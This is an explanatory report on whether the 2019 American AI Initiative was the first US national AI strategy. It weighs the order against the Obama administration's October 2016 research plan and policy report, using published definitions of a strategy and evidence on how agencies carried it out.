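# Was Trump's 2019 American AI Initiative the First US National AI Strategy?

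## The claim and what it would take for it to be true

The American AI Initiative is a federal programme on artificial intelligence (AI) that President Donald Trump launched on 11 February 2019 by signing Executive Order 13859, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Near the end of his first term, the White House described it as the first national AI strategy. President Barack Obama's administration had already published two documents on AI in October 2016, a strategic plan for government-funded research (the 2016 research plan) and a companion report on broader AI policy (the 2016 policy report). Whether the White House was right depends partly on what those documents contained and partly on how strictly "strategy" is defined.

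### The release of 12 January 2021

The plainest official version of the claim dates from 12 January 2021, eight days before Trump left office. The White House said his administration had "issued the first ever national AI strategy" when it announced a new National AI Initiative Office. The American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential papers, holds a copy of the announcement under the title *The White House Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office* and attributes it to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP).

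That sentence does not name the strategy, but the rest of the release suggests that it is the American AI Initiative, which heads a list of policies that Congress had just written into law. A page on the White House's AI website, from the last weeks of the administration, makes this almost certain. Both texts begin with the same phrase about the "strategic importance of AI to the Nation's future economy and security", but the web page then gives the American AI Initiative and its executive order number in place of the "first ever national AI strategy". The web page keeps the administration's other superlatives, such as the "first-ever national AI research institutes". An editor may have doubted the claim about the strategy, or may only have wanted to be specific.

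It is also unclear from the release whether "first" means first in the world or first for the United States. In the same sentence, the White House called its regulatory guidance "the world's first", so its writers would probably have used those words for the strategy too if they had meant them. The more natural reading is the first national AI strategy of the United States, and this report tests that claim.

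Further down, the White House listed "regular updates" to the national AI research and development plan among the newly codified policies, and said these updates had been "initiated by the White House in 2019". The plan being updated was the 2016 research plan, which the release never named. "Initiated" is defensible, since the edition of June 2019 (the 2019 update) was the first revision, but a reader who had never heard of the 2016 research plan could easily conclude that the plan itself began under Trump. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, mentioned the earlier plan on its page for *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), where it introduced the 2019 update as building on "the first National AI R&D Strategic Plan released in 2016".

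Leaving out a predecessor's work is not in itself evidence of bad faith. The White House's *Key Strategic Documents*, a dated list of the administration's AI papers, starts in June 2017 and so includes neither of the October 2016 documents, as expected for a list of one administration's work. A defender of the release could also reasonably answer the charge of inconsistency by arguing that a research plan is not a national strategy. NITRD presented the 2019 update as written "in support of" the American AI Initiative, which makes the research plan one part of a wider effort. The White House could therefore acknowledge an earlier research plan and still claim the first strategy. This defense holds only if the Initiative really was wider and a research plan alone does not count as a "national AI strategy".

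### Three neighbouring claims

People easily confuse the claim with three others. The first is that Executive Order 13859 was the first executive order on AI. The second is that Trump was the first president to make AI a research priority. That claim goes back at least to May 2018, when the White House used the words "first in history" about his budget request for fiscal year 2019, according to Health Data Management's *White House holds summit on artificial intelligence with industry*. The third is that the American AI Initiative was the world's first national AI strategy.

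Each can be true or false independently of the others. A president could sign the first executive order on AI without producing a strategy, and a country could publish its first strategy after other countries published theirs.

### Chronology

- 3 May 2016: the Obama administration announces a Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, drawn from across the federal agencies. On 15 June the subcommittee directs NITRD to write a national research plan for AI, as NITRD recorded in *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016).
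- 12 October 2016: the administration releases the 2016 research plan, a date that NITRD gave in its newsletter that month. The cover letter of the 2016 policy report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), carries the same date.
- 10 May 2018: the Trump White House holds a summit on AI for American industry, which OSTP wrote up in its *Summary of the 2018 White House Summit on AI for American Industry* (2018). More than 100 officials, researchers and business leaders attend. The charter of a new Select Committee on AI bears the same date.
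- 11 February 2019: Trump signs Executive Order 13859 and so launches the American AI Initiative.
- June 2019: the Trump administration publishes the 2019 update of the research plan.
- 12 January 2021: the White House opens the National AI Initiative Office and makes the claim.

The Obama administration published the 2016 documents a little over three months before leaving office, so it had almost no time to carry them out. Trump signed his order about two years into a four-year term and had nearly two more years to act on it. Any comparison of results, though not of the texts themselves, has to allow for that difference.

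### The federal bodies, and what an executive order can do

Obama and Trump worked through many of the same bodies. OSTP, created by a 1976 law, advises the president on policy and budgets involving science and technology. Its director also manages the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which describes itself as the "principal means" by which the executive branch coordinates science and technology policy across agencies. One of the NSTC's main jobs is to set national goals for federal research spending. It works through committees and subcommittees whose members come from the agencies. The 2016 AI subcommittee included members from the Departments of Defense, Labor and the Treasury, the CIA, and the Social Security Administration. The Select Committee of 2018 is also an NSTC body.

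The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) program dates back to the High-Performance Computing Act of 1991. In 2016 it had 21 member agencies, and more than 35 others took part. To write the 2016 research plan, it assembled a task force with experts from 16 departments and agencies. NITRD described the assignment as defining federal priorities for AI research, especially in areas industry was unlikely to address. This matters for the argument over the word "strategy" because the assignment was national, covering the whole federal government, but limited to research.

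An executive order is a signed, published instruction from the president to federal agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024), a valid order has the force of law until Congress, a court or a president undoes it, and its authority comes from either the Constitution or powers that Congress has delegated. A plan published by the NSTC does not have the force of law on its own.

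The limits of executive orders are just as important. Congress controls spending, so a president cannot use an order to spend more than Congress has appropriated. Executive Order 13859 could direct agencies to favour AI within their budgets, but it could not enlarge those budgets. Orders are also easy to reverse. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a 1992 order that made federal contractors tell their employees they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed it in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's decision in 2001, and Obama reversed Bush's in 2009. Signing an order also does not guarantee that it will achieve its aim. In his first week in office, Obama signed an order meant to start closing the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay, but the facility was still open when the Service wrote in July 2024.

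By the time of the January 2021 release, the American AI Initiative no longer rested on an executive order alone. The White House reported that the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 had put the Initiative's five lines of effort into law: research investment, federal data and computing, technical standards, the workforce and work with allies. This made the programme more durable, because a later president could not repeal a statute alone. But the White House's claim to a first is about the February 2019 launch, and a law passed later cannot settle what the programme was then.

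### Published definitions

No official American definition of a national AI strategy governs the question. The nearest thing is a general one. In 2004 a House subcommittee asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditing agency of Congress, what an effective national strategy looks like. GAO's *Combating Terrorism* (2004) reported that no law or executive rule prescribed a consistent set of features and that no commonly accepted set existed either. GAO therefore put together its own list of six desirable characteristics:

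- a statement of purpose, scope and method
- a definition of the problem, with an assessment of risks
- goals, activities and measures of performance
- resources and investments
- the roles and responsibilities of the organisations involved
- a plan for integration and implementation

GAO then compared seven strategies of the George W. Bush administration with its list of six characteristics. None covered every element of resources and investments, and most had no clear priorities, milestones or performance measures. The National Security Strategy, one of Washington's most established strategy documents, addressed only one characteristic, and only partially. GAO still called all seven national strategies. The list is therefore best used to measure a strategy's quality, and a document that scores badly on it may still count as a national strategy.

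The most usable definition of an AI strategy comes from *Building an AI World* (Dutton, 2018), a survey by the Canadian research organisation CIFAR. It defines an AI strategy as a "set of coordinated government policies" with the clear aim of maximising the benefits of AI and minimising its costs for the economy and society. Dutton called "coordinated" the key word. He excluded general innovation strategies that merely mention AI, and single initiatives such as Nigeria's plan for a robotics and AI agency. He counted 18 strategies as of November 2018, and put the United States, along with Russia, in a separate group of countries that had AI policies but no coordinated strategy.

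At first sight that helps the Trump White House, since it leaves the field clear three months before the order. But Dutton was describing the landscape of 2018, under a different president from the one whose administration wrote the 2016 documents. A strategy that had lapsed and a strategy that had never existed would look the same in such a survey. His criteria were also generous in ways that could favour the 2016 documents. Half of his 18 strategies were "guiding" documents, which set out objectives for later policy and came with no funding when governments first announced them. Nor did he insist on breadth: he described Canada's strategy and South Korea's as focused almost exclusively on research and talent, and counted both. (CIFAR runs the Canadian one, so it had a reason to like a definition that admits research programmes, though Dutton applied it evenly.)

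Kung (2020), in the second edition of *Building an AI World*, asked for slightly more, an "overarching framework" that guides a government's AI policies. Kung listed the American AI Initiative as the United States' strategy, with a release date of February 2019 and no funding figure. Kung also classed the 2019 update as one of the Initiative's research measures, as a defender of the White House would.

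In *An overview of national AI strategies and policies*, written for the OECD, Galindo, Perset and Sheeka (2021) considered how strategies are implemented. They wrote that strategies often begin with a report, roadmap or white paper that frames high-level goals, and that policy design and development often follow. The 2016 documents could also be seen this way, as a first stage that the next administration might or might not take further. Galindo and colleagues put most weight on coordination across government, and noted that some countries also track budgets and specific targets.

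### Four tests

These sources disagree about where to draw the line, but they keep returning to the same properties. Four questions cover most of the ground.

1. Who issued the document? Coordination requires someone with the authority to coordinate. GAO listed the president as the issuer of the National Security Strategy and of the homeland security strategy, among others. Dutton, however, accepted white papers and task-force reports, so the lack of a president's signature weakens a candidate without ruling it out.
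2. How much of AI policy does it cover? Dutton's eight policy areas provide a scale: scientific research, talent, skills and the future of work, industry, ethics, data and digital infrastructure, AI in government, and inclusion. Only five of his 18 strategies touched all eight, and seven touched four or fewer.
3. Does it instruct agencies to act by set dates? This separates an instruction from advice. It is stricter than anything in Dutton's definition, under which a guiding document qualifies, and it naturally favours an executive order over a report.
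4. Does it have money and milestones? Many accepted strategies would do badly here. Of the 16 that Kung listed as new since late 2018, eight had no funding figure. Since an executive order cannot appropriate money, the fair question for the 2019 order is whether it steered existing budgets, and whether anyone could later check the progress it called for.

The White House's claim is true only if the American AI Initiative qualifies as a national strategy and nothing the federal government published earlier does. A lenient standard makes the first condition easier to meet but the second harder, because a standard that admits unfunded guiding documents may well admit those of October 2016. A stricter standard has the opposite effect, and the strictest would leave the United States with no national strategy at all. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial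 Intelligence Era*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, found that a comprehensive national strategy was still getting relatively little attention even after the second Trump administration issued its AI Action Plan in July 2025. For the claim to be true, the standard has to exclude the 2016 documents and include the 2019 order, on grounds that a person could defend without knowing which president it would favour.

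## What the Obama administration published in October 2016

### How the documents came about

On 3 May 2016, the Obama White House announced its AI subcommittee and a series of public workshops. The notice, carried by the robotics news site Robohub, promised four workshops and a public report later that year. OSTP held five workshops between late May and early July, on law and governance, AI for social good, emerging uses of the technology, safety and control, and economic effects. The National Science and Technology Council counted more than 2,000 in-person attendees.

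OSTP also asked for written comments in June and received 161. Felten and Lyons (2016), two OSTP officials, published them on 6 September and said the request was part of a "White House Future of Artificial Intelligence initiative". Trump's American AI Initiative was therefore not the first White House effort on AI to be called an initiative, although the shared label means little by itself.

The research plan was written at the same time. On 15 June, the subcommittee asked NITRD to address the supply of AI researchers as well as research priorities. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, chaired the task force that wrote the plan. Parker later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House. Other members came from agencies including NASA, the National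 Institutes of Health and the National Security Agency. The task force drew on a White House budget office survey of every agency that invested in information technology research.

NITRD put the government's 2015 investment in unclassified AI-related research at about $1.1 billion. The policy report repeats that figure and adds a preliminary estimate of $1.2 billion for 2016. NITRD thought better coordination would make this spending more effective. Several of its working groups touched on AI, but none was set up to coordinate AI research across agencies.

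### The 2016 research plan

The plan rests on an economic argument. Companies were investing heavily in AI, but some research is a public good, meaning that its benefits spread well beyond whoever pays for it, and companies tend to underinvest in such work. NITRD therefore concentrated on what industry would probably leave undone. Somewhat confusingly for the present question, it gave the name "strategy" to each of its seven research priorities:

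1. Make long-term investments in AI research. This meant funding work that might take ten years or more to pay off, including better machine perception, more capable robots, specialised hardware, and general-purpose AI, which most researchers then thought was decades away.
2. Develop effective methods for human-AI collaboration. NITRD wanted systems that know when to interrupt a user, for example, and speech recognition that can cope with heavy accents and children's voices.
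3. Understand and address the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI. Researchers were to find ways of building systems whose decisions people can inspect for bias. One design that NITRD suggested for study has a separate monitoring program to check the main system's actions against ethical or legal rules.
4. Ensure the safety and security of AI systems. The work included explaining a system's results, verifying that it meets its specification, and defending it against attackers who contaminate its training data. NITRD also asked for research on confining systems that might one day rewrite their own software.
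5. Develop shared public datasets and environments for AI training and testing. NITRD wanted the government to release data it already held, where it could do so safely, and to contribute to open-source software.
6. Measure and evaluate AI technologies through standards and benchmarks. The models were existing government tests of face recognition and text retrieval. NITRD also suggested that agencies write AI standards into their requests for proposals.
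7. Better understand the national AI research workforce. No official figures existed, so the request was for studies of supply and demand.

The plan ends with two recommendations. The first was for agencies to work through NITRD to develop an "implementation framework" for coordinating their research. NITRD said that it should also consider forming an interagency working group on AI, and that new funding programmes "may need to be established" once the framework existed. The second recommendation, to study the research workforce, largely repeats the seventh priority. NITRD left further planning, including the detailed roadmaps, for later.

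The plan did not set a research agenda for individual agencies. They would follow their own missions and budgets, as long as the overall portfolio stayed consistent with the plan. NITRD also said the plan did not "set policy on the research or use of AI technologies", and it left the effects on jobs and the economy to others. Defenders of the Trump White House's claim can cite the policy disclaimer as strong support.

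### The 2016 policy report

The companion report covers wider policy questions, including regulation, the workforce, fairness and safety, the government's own use of AI, international cooperation, cybersecurity and weapons. The National Science and Technology Council published it through the White House, and it remains available in the archive of Obama's White House website.

The NSTC reported that commenters generally agreed that broad rules for AI research or practice would be a mistake at that stage. It advised officials to ask first whether existing rules covered a risk, and to consider how new rules might hinder innovation before adding them. A rule permitting routine commercial flights by small drones had already taken effect in August 2016, and the Department of Transportation had issued a policy on automated vehicles in September. The NSTC also wanted AI developers to learn about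 safety from the engineers who build aircraft and power plants. It judged that long-term worries about superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy.

The report has 23 recommendations. Nineteen are for the federal government or some part of it, and the other four are for industry, universities, AI and safety professionals, and a loose category of "private and public institutions". Three of them give an idea of what the NSTC wanted from agencies:

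- Some judges were using commercial software to score the risk that a defendant would reoffend, and journalists at ProPublica had published evidence that one such tool was racially biased. The NSTC recommended that agencies review the terms of their grants to states and cities, so that any AI system bought with federal money for decisions of this kind would be sufficiently transparent and have evidence of fairness behind it.
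- The Department of Labor had a research budget of $14 million, against more than $30 billion at the National Institutes of Health, and so had little capacity to try out AI tutoring for workers without degrees. The NSTC suggested that agencies explore creating small research organisations modelled on DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research.
- Airlines share data on safety incidents, but carmakers had no comparable system. The NSTC asked the Department of Transportation to work with industry and researchers on sharing more, which would help to train and test automated vehicles on rare and dangerous situations.

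Only one of the 23 recommendations has a deadline. The NSTC wanted the Executive Office of the President to publish a study of AI and jobs by the end of 2016, and the White House released *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) on 20 December. In it, the White House predicted that AI would continue to create wealth, but that "aggressive policy action" would be needed to help the Americans who lost out. Staff from the White House's economic, domestic policy and budget offices contributed to the announcement alongside OSTP, so by then AI policy was no longer only the science advisers' work. But the administration had a month left in office and could do little to carry out its own advice.

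### What people called them in 2016

The letter that opens the research plan, dated 13 October, is the closest the Obama administration came in these documents to saying it had a national AI strategy. Its signatories, Bryan Biegel and James Kurose, wrote that the White House had directed the creation of "a national strategy for research and development in artificial intelligence", in the version NITRD published. They also shortened the plan's title to "AI Strategic Plan", dropping the reference to research.

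Elsewhere, officials described the documents more modestly. The NSTC called its policy report "a contribution toward preparing the United States" for a future with more AI, and called the companion document a strategic plan for federally funded research. *The Administration's Report on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the White House post by Felten and Lyons announcing the release, described the plan the same way. The post's title suggests that the White House regarded the policy report as the main news and the research plan as a supplement.

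Neither document contains the phrase "national AI strategy" or any claim to be the first of its kind. An official may still have used the phrase or made the claim in a speech or interview that autumn. Obama was due to host a White House conference in Pittsburgh on 13 October that included AI as a topic.

Outsiders mostly followed the official wording. *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a notice from the privacy group EPIC, presents the plan as one for federally funded research. Popular Science's *The White House Sizes Up The Future Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on the day of release, treats it as a guide to research spending, but adds that the two documents combined offer "a comprehensive view of the problems", which falls short of a strategy for them. Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI*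 (2016) does use the word, saying that the White House has "outlined its strategy" for promoting AI research and development. The same article criticizes the White House for having "punted" most of the bigger questions to future legislators.

### How the documents do on the four tests

Obama signed neither document. Biegel and Kurose co-chaired the NITRD subcommittee, a fairly junior level for a national strategy. The policy report carries more weight because its letter is from John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the US Chief Technology Officer. Both documents came out under the NSTC, which coordinates the agencies. That would satisfy Dutton, who accepted task-force reports, but it carries much less authority than a presidential directive.

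The plan alone covers roughly four of Dutton's eight policy areas: scientific research, talent, ethics and data. The policy report adds AI in government, skills and the future of work, and inclusion. Industry, the eighth area, has the weakest coverage, although the NSTC suggested that the government act as an early customer for AI products. Together, the two documents cover seven areas, or eight on a generous count, which would make them at least as broad as a typical strategy on Dutton's list.

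Both documents fail the test of giving agencies instructions and dates. The NSTC worded all 23 of the policy report's recommendations as things agencies and others "should" do, so an agency could have ignored them all without disobeying an order. The research plan is slightly firmer, because NITRD expected agencies to keep their combined research consistent with it, but NITRD set no deadlines and no way to determine which agencies had fallen short.

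The two documents do little better on money and milestones. The $1.1 billion is what agencies were already spending, and neither document came with a new budget. The NSTC argued for a "steady increase" in AI research funding without naming a sum. It discussed milestones at some length, but these marked progress in the technology, such as a robot that could clean a house as well as a person, so they couldn't be used to check whether the government had done what it planned.

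### Is a research plan a national strategy?

The plan's title describes a strategy for research, though its use of "national" and "strategic plan" is the obvious argument for counting it as a national AI strategy. In documents of this kind, "national" means that the plan applies across federal agencies, and "strategic" means that it sets priorities. Such titles were common. NITRD's list of related documents included the National Privacy Research Strategy and the Federal Cybersecurity Research and Development Strategic Plan, and few people would call the former the country's strategy on privacy.

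A better argument is that research was most of what the federal government did about AI in 2016. The government had decided against broad regulation and was a major funder of the science, so a plan for that funding covered a large part of federal AI policy. Dutton counted Canada's strategy even though it dealt almost entirely with research and talent, and it would be odd to hold the United States to a stricter standard.

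Canada's government, however, presented its programme as the national AI strategy, whereas NITRD explicitly said that its plan set no AI policy. Anyone who calls NITRD's plan a national AI strategy therefore needs a good reason to do so.

The companion report may supply the policy that the plan lacks. NITRD could leave policy out of the plan partly because the NSTC was covering it in the companion report. The council released both documents at the same time, and both drew on the same workshops and comments. Together, they cover research and policy, so the objection that the plan covers only research is much weaker.

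Both 2016 documents are advisory, which leaves the objection that advice is not a strategy. The NSTC itself recommended that the government develop "a government-wide strategy on international engagement related to AI" and complete a single government-wide policy on autonomous weapons, so in its view neither was finished. Even so, Dutton counted guiding documents as strategies, and GAO did not insist on budgets or milestones. By those standards the two documents together qualify, with the policy report supplying the breadth that the plan lacks. They fall short only if a national strategy must also tell agencies what to do and by when.

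## What the 2019 order did, and whether it was a strategy

Trump opened Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2019), by committing the United States to keeping its lead in AI through "a coordinated Federal Government strategy, the American AI Initiative". The six-page order gave the White House a signed presidential document to support its later claim. Calling the initiative a strategy proves little by itself, since NITRD had also used the word freely in 2016.

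### The text of the order

Trump set out five principles. The United States should achieve technical breakthroughs, develop standards and remove barriers to deployment, train workers, protect civil liberties and public trust, and open foreign markets to American AI while keeping critical technology away from rivals. The six objectives that follow largely repeat these principles. The last is an action plan to protect the American advantage in AI, under a national security memorandum Trump signed the same day.

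The instructions to agencies come after that, and most have deadlines:

- **Research budgets.** Agencies that fund or perform research had to consider AI a priority and budget an "appropriate" amount for it. Each year, within 90 days of receiving their appropriations, they had to say which programmes the priority applied to and estimate the spending on each.
- **Data and computing.** The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, had 90 days to ask the public which federal datasets needed better access or quality. Six agencies, including NASA and the Department of Energy, were to give AI projects more of their high-performance computing. The Select Committee on AI had 180 days to report to the president on cloud computing for research.
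- **Regulation.** OMB had 180 days to send agencies a memorandum on regulating AI, and had to publish a draft for comment first. Agencies with regulatory powers then had another 180 days to submit plans for following it.
- **Technical standards.** The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, had 180 days to plan the government's role in developing AI standards.
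- **Workforce.** Agencies that give educational grants were to consider AI a priority in their existing fellowship and service programmes, with a preference for American citizens where the law allowed. The Select Committee had 90 days to make recommendations on education.
- **Protection.** The national security adviser had to organise the action plan and get it to the president within 120 days. It could be classified "in full or in part", so outsiders may never be able to judge this part of the Initiative.

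The order appropriates no money, and agencies were to carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations". It also defines artificial intelligence oddly, as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI". Read literally, this definition would exclude every privately funded system, although the section on regulation plainly concerns private companies' products.

The order mentions neither of the October 2016 documents. Trump did cite a February 2016 Obama order on the Federal Privacy Council, so his staff had no rule against mentioning the previous administration. But executive orders usually cite earlier documents because they rely on them legally, and this one had no legal need to cite a research plan. The omission is therefore weaker evidence that the administration wanted to hide the earlier work than it would be in a press release.

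### The order on the four tests

On authority, the order does as well as any document could. The president signed it, and he named the Select Committee as coordinator.

The 2019 order was much broader than the 2016 research plan. Of Dutton's eight policy areas, it clearly covered research, talent, skills, data and industry, and it addressed ethics through civil liberties and the regulatory guidance. That makes six areas, or seven if its limited attention to the government's own use of AI counts, against roughly four for the research plan. It did not address inclusion. The two 2016 documents together covered seven or eight areas, so the order was no broader than the pair. Its main addition was the protection of American technology from rivals, for which Dutton had no category.

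The order's strongest advantage over the 2016 documents is its instructions and dates, since those documents had almost none. In *Trump Issues an American AI Initiative That's Short on Details, Funding*, Bloomberg Government analyst Cornillie counted 11 directives for agencies to carry out within 90 to 180 days. But some of the wording is loose. An agency head who "shall consider" AI a priority "as appropriate" can comply without changing anything. The firmest deadlines applied to OMB, NIST and the Select Committee, and mostly required notices, reports and plans.

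The order is weakest on funding and milestones. Trump set no targets for research spending, graduates or datasets released, so nobody could later say whether the Initiative had succeeded. The annual spending estimates were a modest improvement because they would at least show whether agencies were moving money towards AI.

The order meets Dutton's definition of a national strategy because it coordinates a set of policies with a clear aim. It would fall short on two items on GAO's list, resources and performance measures, as strategies commonly do.

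### The reaction in February 2019

Critics complained mainly about funding. The Fortune article *Trump's Artificial Intelligence Initiative Needs to Show Us the Money* (Vanian, 2019) contrasted the order with France's promise of nearly $1.85 billion by 2022 and a British plan worth $1.3 billion. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Bloomberg Government that without additional funding the Initiative "likely will fall flat". Amir Husain, who ran an AI company in Texas, asked, "What exactly is the strategy?"

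The administration replied that appropriating money was up to Congress, according to the Associated Press report *Trump calls for investment in artificial intelligence* (O'Brien, 2019). That is legally correct, but a president can ask Congress for more money. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, who welcomed the order, urged the administration to do so.

Some critics thought that Trump had merely relabelled existing work. Lashinsky (2019), in *Data Sheet—President Trump's A.I. Plan Is Management Consultant Fluff*, argued that agencies could share data and support education without an executive order. Cornillie made the narrower point that opening government data to AI researchers had been federal policy since at least October 2016, when the Obama administration published what he called "its own AI strategy". The criticism is fair but incomplete, because gathering scattered programmes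 under one coordinator is a large part of what a strategy does, and Dutton's definition does not require new policies.

Watney (2019), in *Trump's Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, raised a more damaging objection about enforcement. He called the order a "good first step" but doubted that another document about priorities would change the behaviour of agency heads who already had too many. He wanted Congress to provide money and require regular progress reports. He also thought the order missed the most obvious source of talent, the foreign students who take advanced science degrees in the United States and then cannot get visas to stay.

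Defenders valued the order as a signal. The Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, collected its experts' views in *White House AI Executive Order and DoD AI Strategy* (2019). Gregory Allen thought it important that the order made AI a formal priority in the coming budget request. Kara Frederick conceded that it was "slim on the details, but that's okay", because it was useful for showing where the country should invest. Steve Harris of the contractor Dell EMC Federal told Bloomberg Government that some agencies did not feel empowered to work on AI, and that a mandate would help their managers. Lynne Parker of OSTP defended the order as a set of actions needed to harness AI "for the good of the American people", in a report carried by the news site MacSurfer.

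Even some sympathetic experts did not think the United States had a finished strategy. Paul Scharre of CNAS welcomed the order and said the next step was for industry, universities and government "to craft a strategy". His colleague Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary who had served under both Obama and Trump, saw the order and the Pentagon's new AI strategy as separate actions that still had to become "a coherent national plan". In November 2019, Axios' *The unanswered questions in America's AI strategy* (2019) reported that unresolved questions, mostly about competition with China, were holding back a coherent strategy. A month later, CNAS (2019) published its own framework for one. CNAS may therefore have had some reason to find fault with the existing framework, but doubts from people who liked the order carry more weight than doubts from its opponents.

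### What agencies carried out

NIST published its standards plan on 9 August 2019, one day before the order's 180-day deadline, after a workshop with more than 400 participants. The plan identified nine areas in which AI needed standards, including safety, trustworthiness and performance testing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) judged in its audit of federal AI work, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), that the plan fully met the order's requirements.

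The regulatory guidance had the same deadline but went much worse. OMB published a draft on 13 January 2020 and the final memorandum on 17 November 2020, fifteen months late. The memorandum gave agencies ten principles to consider before regulating AI and suggested alternatives to regulation, such as pilot programmes and voluntary standards. The delay also pushed the deadline for agencies' own plans from February 2020 to May 2021, when Joe Biden was president and the officials who had written the guidance had left.

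The Select Committee was also supposed to decide which agencies the order covered. OSTP told GAO that it had designated 14 of the 23 civilian agencies in the audit, but it had never announced the list, and some agencies did not know they were on it. OSTP officials answered that any agency with a member on the Select Committee should have known. GAO recommended that OSTP tell agencies which of them had to follow the regulatory memorandum. OSTP officials rejected the recommendation, which GAO still listed as open in July 2024.

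The most detailed study of the order's implementation is Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (December 2022). *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023), a conference version, describes the method more fully. The researchers split three measures into 45 requirements: Executive Order 13859, a second Trump order from December 2020 on the government's own use of AI, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. In October and November 2022, they searched public sources for evidence that agencies had met each requirement, and gave agencies the benefit of the doubt where the wording was ambiguous.

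They could confirm that agencies had implemented nine of the 23 requirements in Executive Order 13859 (39 percent). They found that agencies had failed to implement one (4 percent) and could not establish the status of the other 13 (57 percent). The summary table in the conference version has the "implemented" and "not implemented" headings reversed, as the surrounding text shows.

The large unknown share may mean that agencies did nothing, or that they acted without publishing anything, which the order often allowed. The study is therefore better evidence of poor transparency than of widespread failure. Across the two executive orders, agencies did better on requirements that had a deadline and a specific product, though they often finished late. The cloud computing report, for example, was about 16 months late. NITRD did publish the annual estimates of research spending in its supplement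 to the president's budget.

Lawrence and colleagues also looked for the plans that regulators owed under the OMB memorandum. Only five of 41 agencies had published one. The Department of Energy had written "None" in every section of its plan, while the Department of Health and Human Services listed four planned regulatory actions and 11 laws that allowed it to regulate AI. The researchers had to estimate the figure of 41 because they had asked a member of the Select Committee which agencies the order covered and received no answer. GAO later used OSTP's list and concluded that the requirement applied to seven of the departments it audited. By September 2023, Energy, Justice, and Health and Human Services had submitted plans, but Homeland Security, Transportation, Agriculture and the Interior had not.

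The order could still have been a strategy, because governments often carry out their strategies badly. But the poor implementation weakens the argument that binding agencies set the order apart from the 2016 documents. An agency that did not know the order covered it was under no more practical pressure to act than one reading the NSTC's advice in 2016.

The Stanford researchers used the word "strategy" inconsistently. They called the order one of three pillars of America's AI strategy, but added in a footnote that the United States had no "National AI Strategy" as such, only several documents that together gave strategic guidance.

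### The National AI Initiative Act

Congress gave the Initiative a statutory basis with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The Act was part of the annual defence bill, which became law on 1 January 2021 over Trump's veto. He had objected to other parts of the bill.

The Act also created a committee to advise the president and the new National AI Initiative Office, but it did not regulate AI. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, described the Act as covering "basic study and coordination" and called the 2019 order the guiding document of American AI strategy. Congress evidently thought the programme worth keeping, which counts in the White House's favour, though part of what it kept was the 2016 research plan.

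### How much came from 2016

The administration began revising the research plan in August 2018, six months before the order. It requested public comment and received nearly 50 responses, and no commenter asked it to remove any of the seven strategies. NITRD published the revised plan in June 2019. The plan kept all seven strategies and added new material at the start of each, such as more attention to the future of work in the strategy on human-AI collaboration. It also added an eighth strategy, on partnerships between the government and companies, universities and allies.

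Like the 2016 plan, the update made no recommendations on policy or regulation. It called the earlier plan "prescient" and said other countries had since issued "their own versions of this plan".

The Trump administration's new structure for coordinating AI research also had origins in 2016. The administration presented it as the way to carry out a recommendation NITRD made that year. The structure had three levels: the Select Committee for senior leadership, a group for planning, and another for technical expertise.

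Parker had co-chaired the 2016 task force, and by February 2019 she was leading OSTP's work on AI and preparing the new edition of the plan. Her role in both efforts suggests that the officials responsible saw the two administrations' work as more continuous than the White House later implied in its publicity.

The book *At the Speed of Irrelevance* argues that "today's American AI plan is essentially the 2016 plan", because seven of the eight strategies are the same. It also suggests that OSTP kept Trump from learning about his predecessor's work on AI so that he could claim to be first. The chapter that makes this argument is available online as O'Reilly's *The Great Deception of the 2016 RFI* (an RFI is a request for public comment).

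The second charge is speculation, because people outside the White House can't easily know what Trump's staff told him. OSTP also did not hide the 2016 plan from the public. Michael Kratsios, the White House official in charge of technology policy, named it in the opening letter of the 2019 update and said that seven strategies continued from it.

The first charge is right about the research plan but not about the whole Initiative, because research was only one part of the order. Trump also told OMB to guide regulators, NIST to plan for technical standards and his national security adviser to protect American technology, and none of those instructions came from the 2016 research plan. A fairer comparison would include the 2016 policy report, which covers many of the same subjects as the order, though as NSTC advice rather than presidential instructions. The order omits some of the NSTC's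 concerns, such as autonomous weapons and the fairness of risk scores in criminal courts.

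## Who came first, according to each administration and to outside observers

### How the Trump White House's wording changed

When the Trump White House launched the American AI Initiative on 11 February 2019, it did not call it a first. It issued a fact sheet and a longer summary, *Accelerating America's Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Neither uses the word "first" or "strategy", although Trump's order called the Initiative a coordinated strategy. The summary describes a "multipronged approach" with five areas of emphasis. Press officers may have thought "initiative" was the stronger word, but a White House that believed it had just issued the country's first national AI strategy would probably have said so in the announcement.

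By November 2019, NITRD was calling the American AI Initiative "the United States national strategy for artificial intelligence" in the introduction to its *2016–2019 Progress Report* on federal AI research. Two paragraphs later, it noted that the 2019 update of the research plan "builds upon the 2016 version". The two statements are compatible because NITRD did not call the Initiative the first national strategy.

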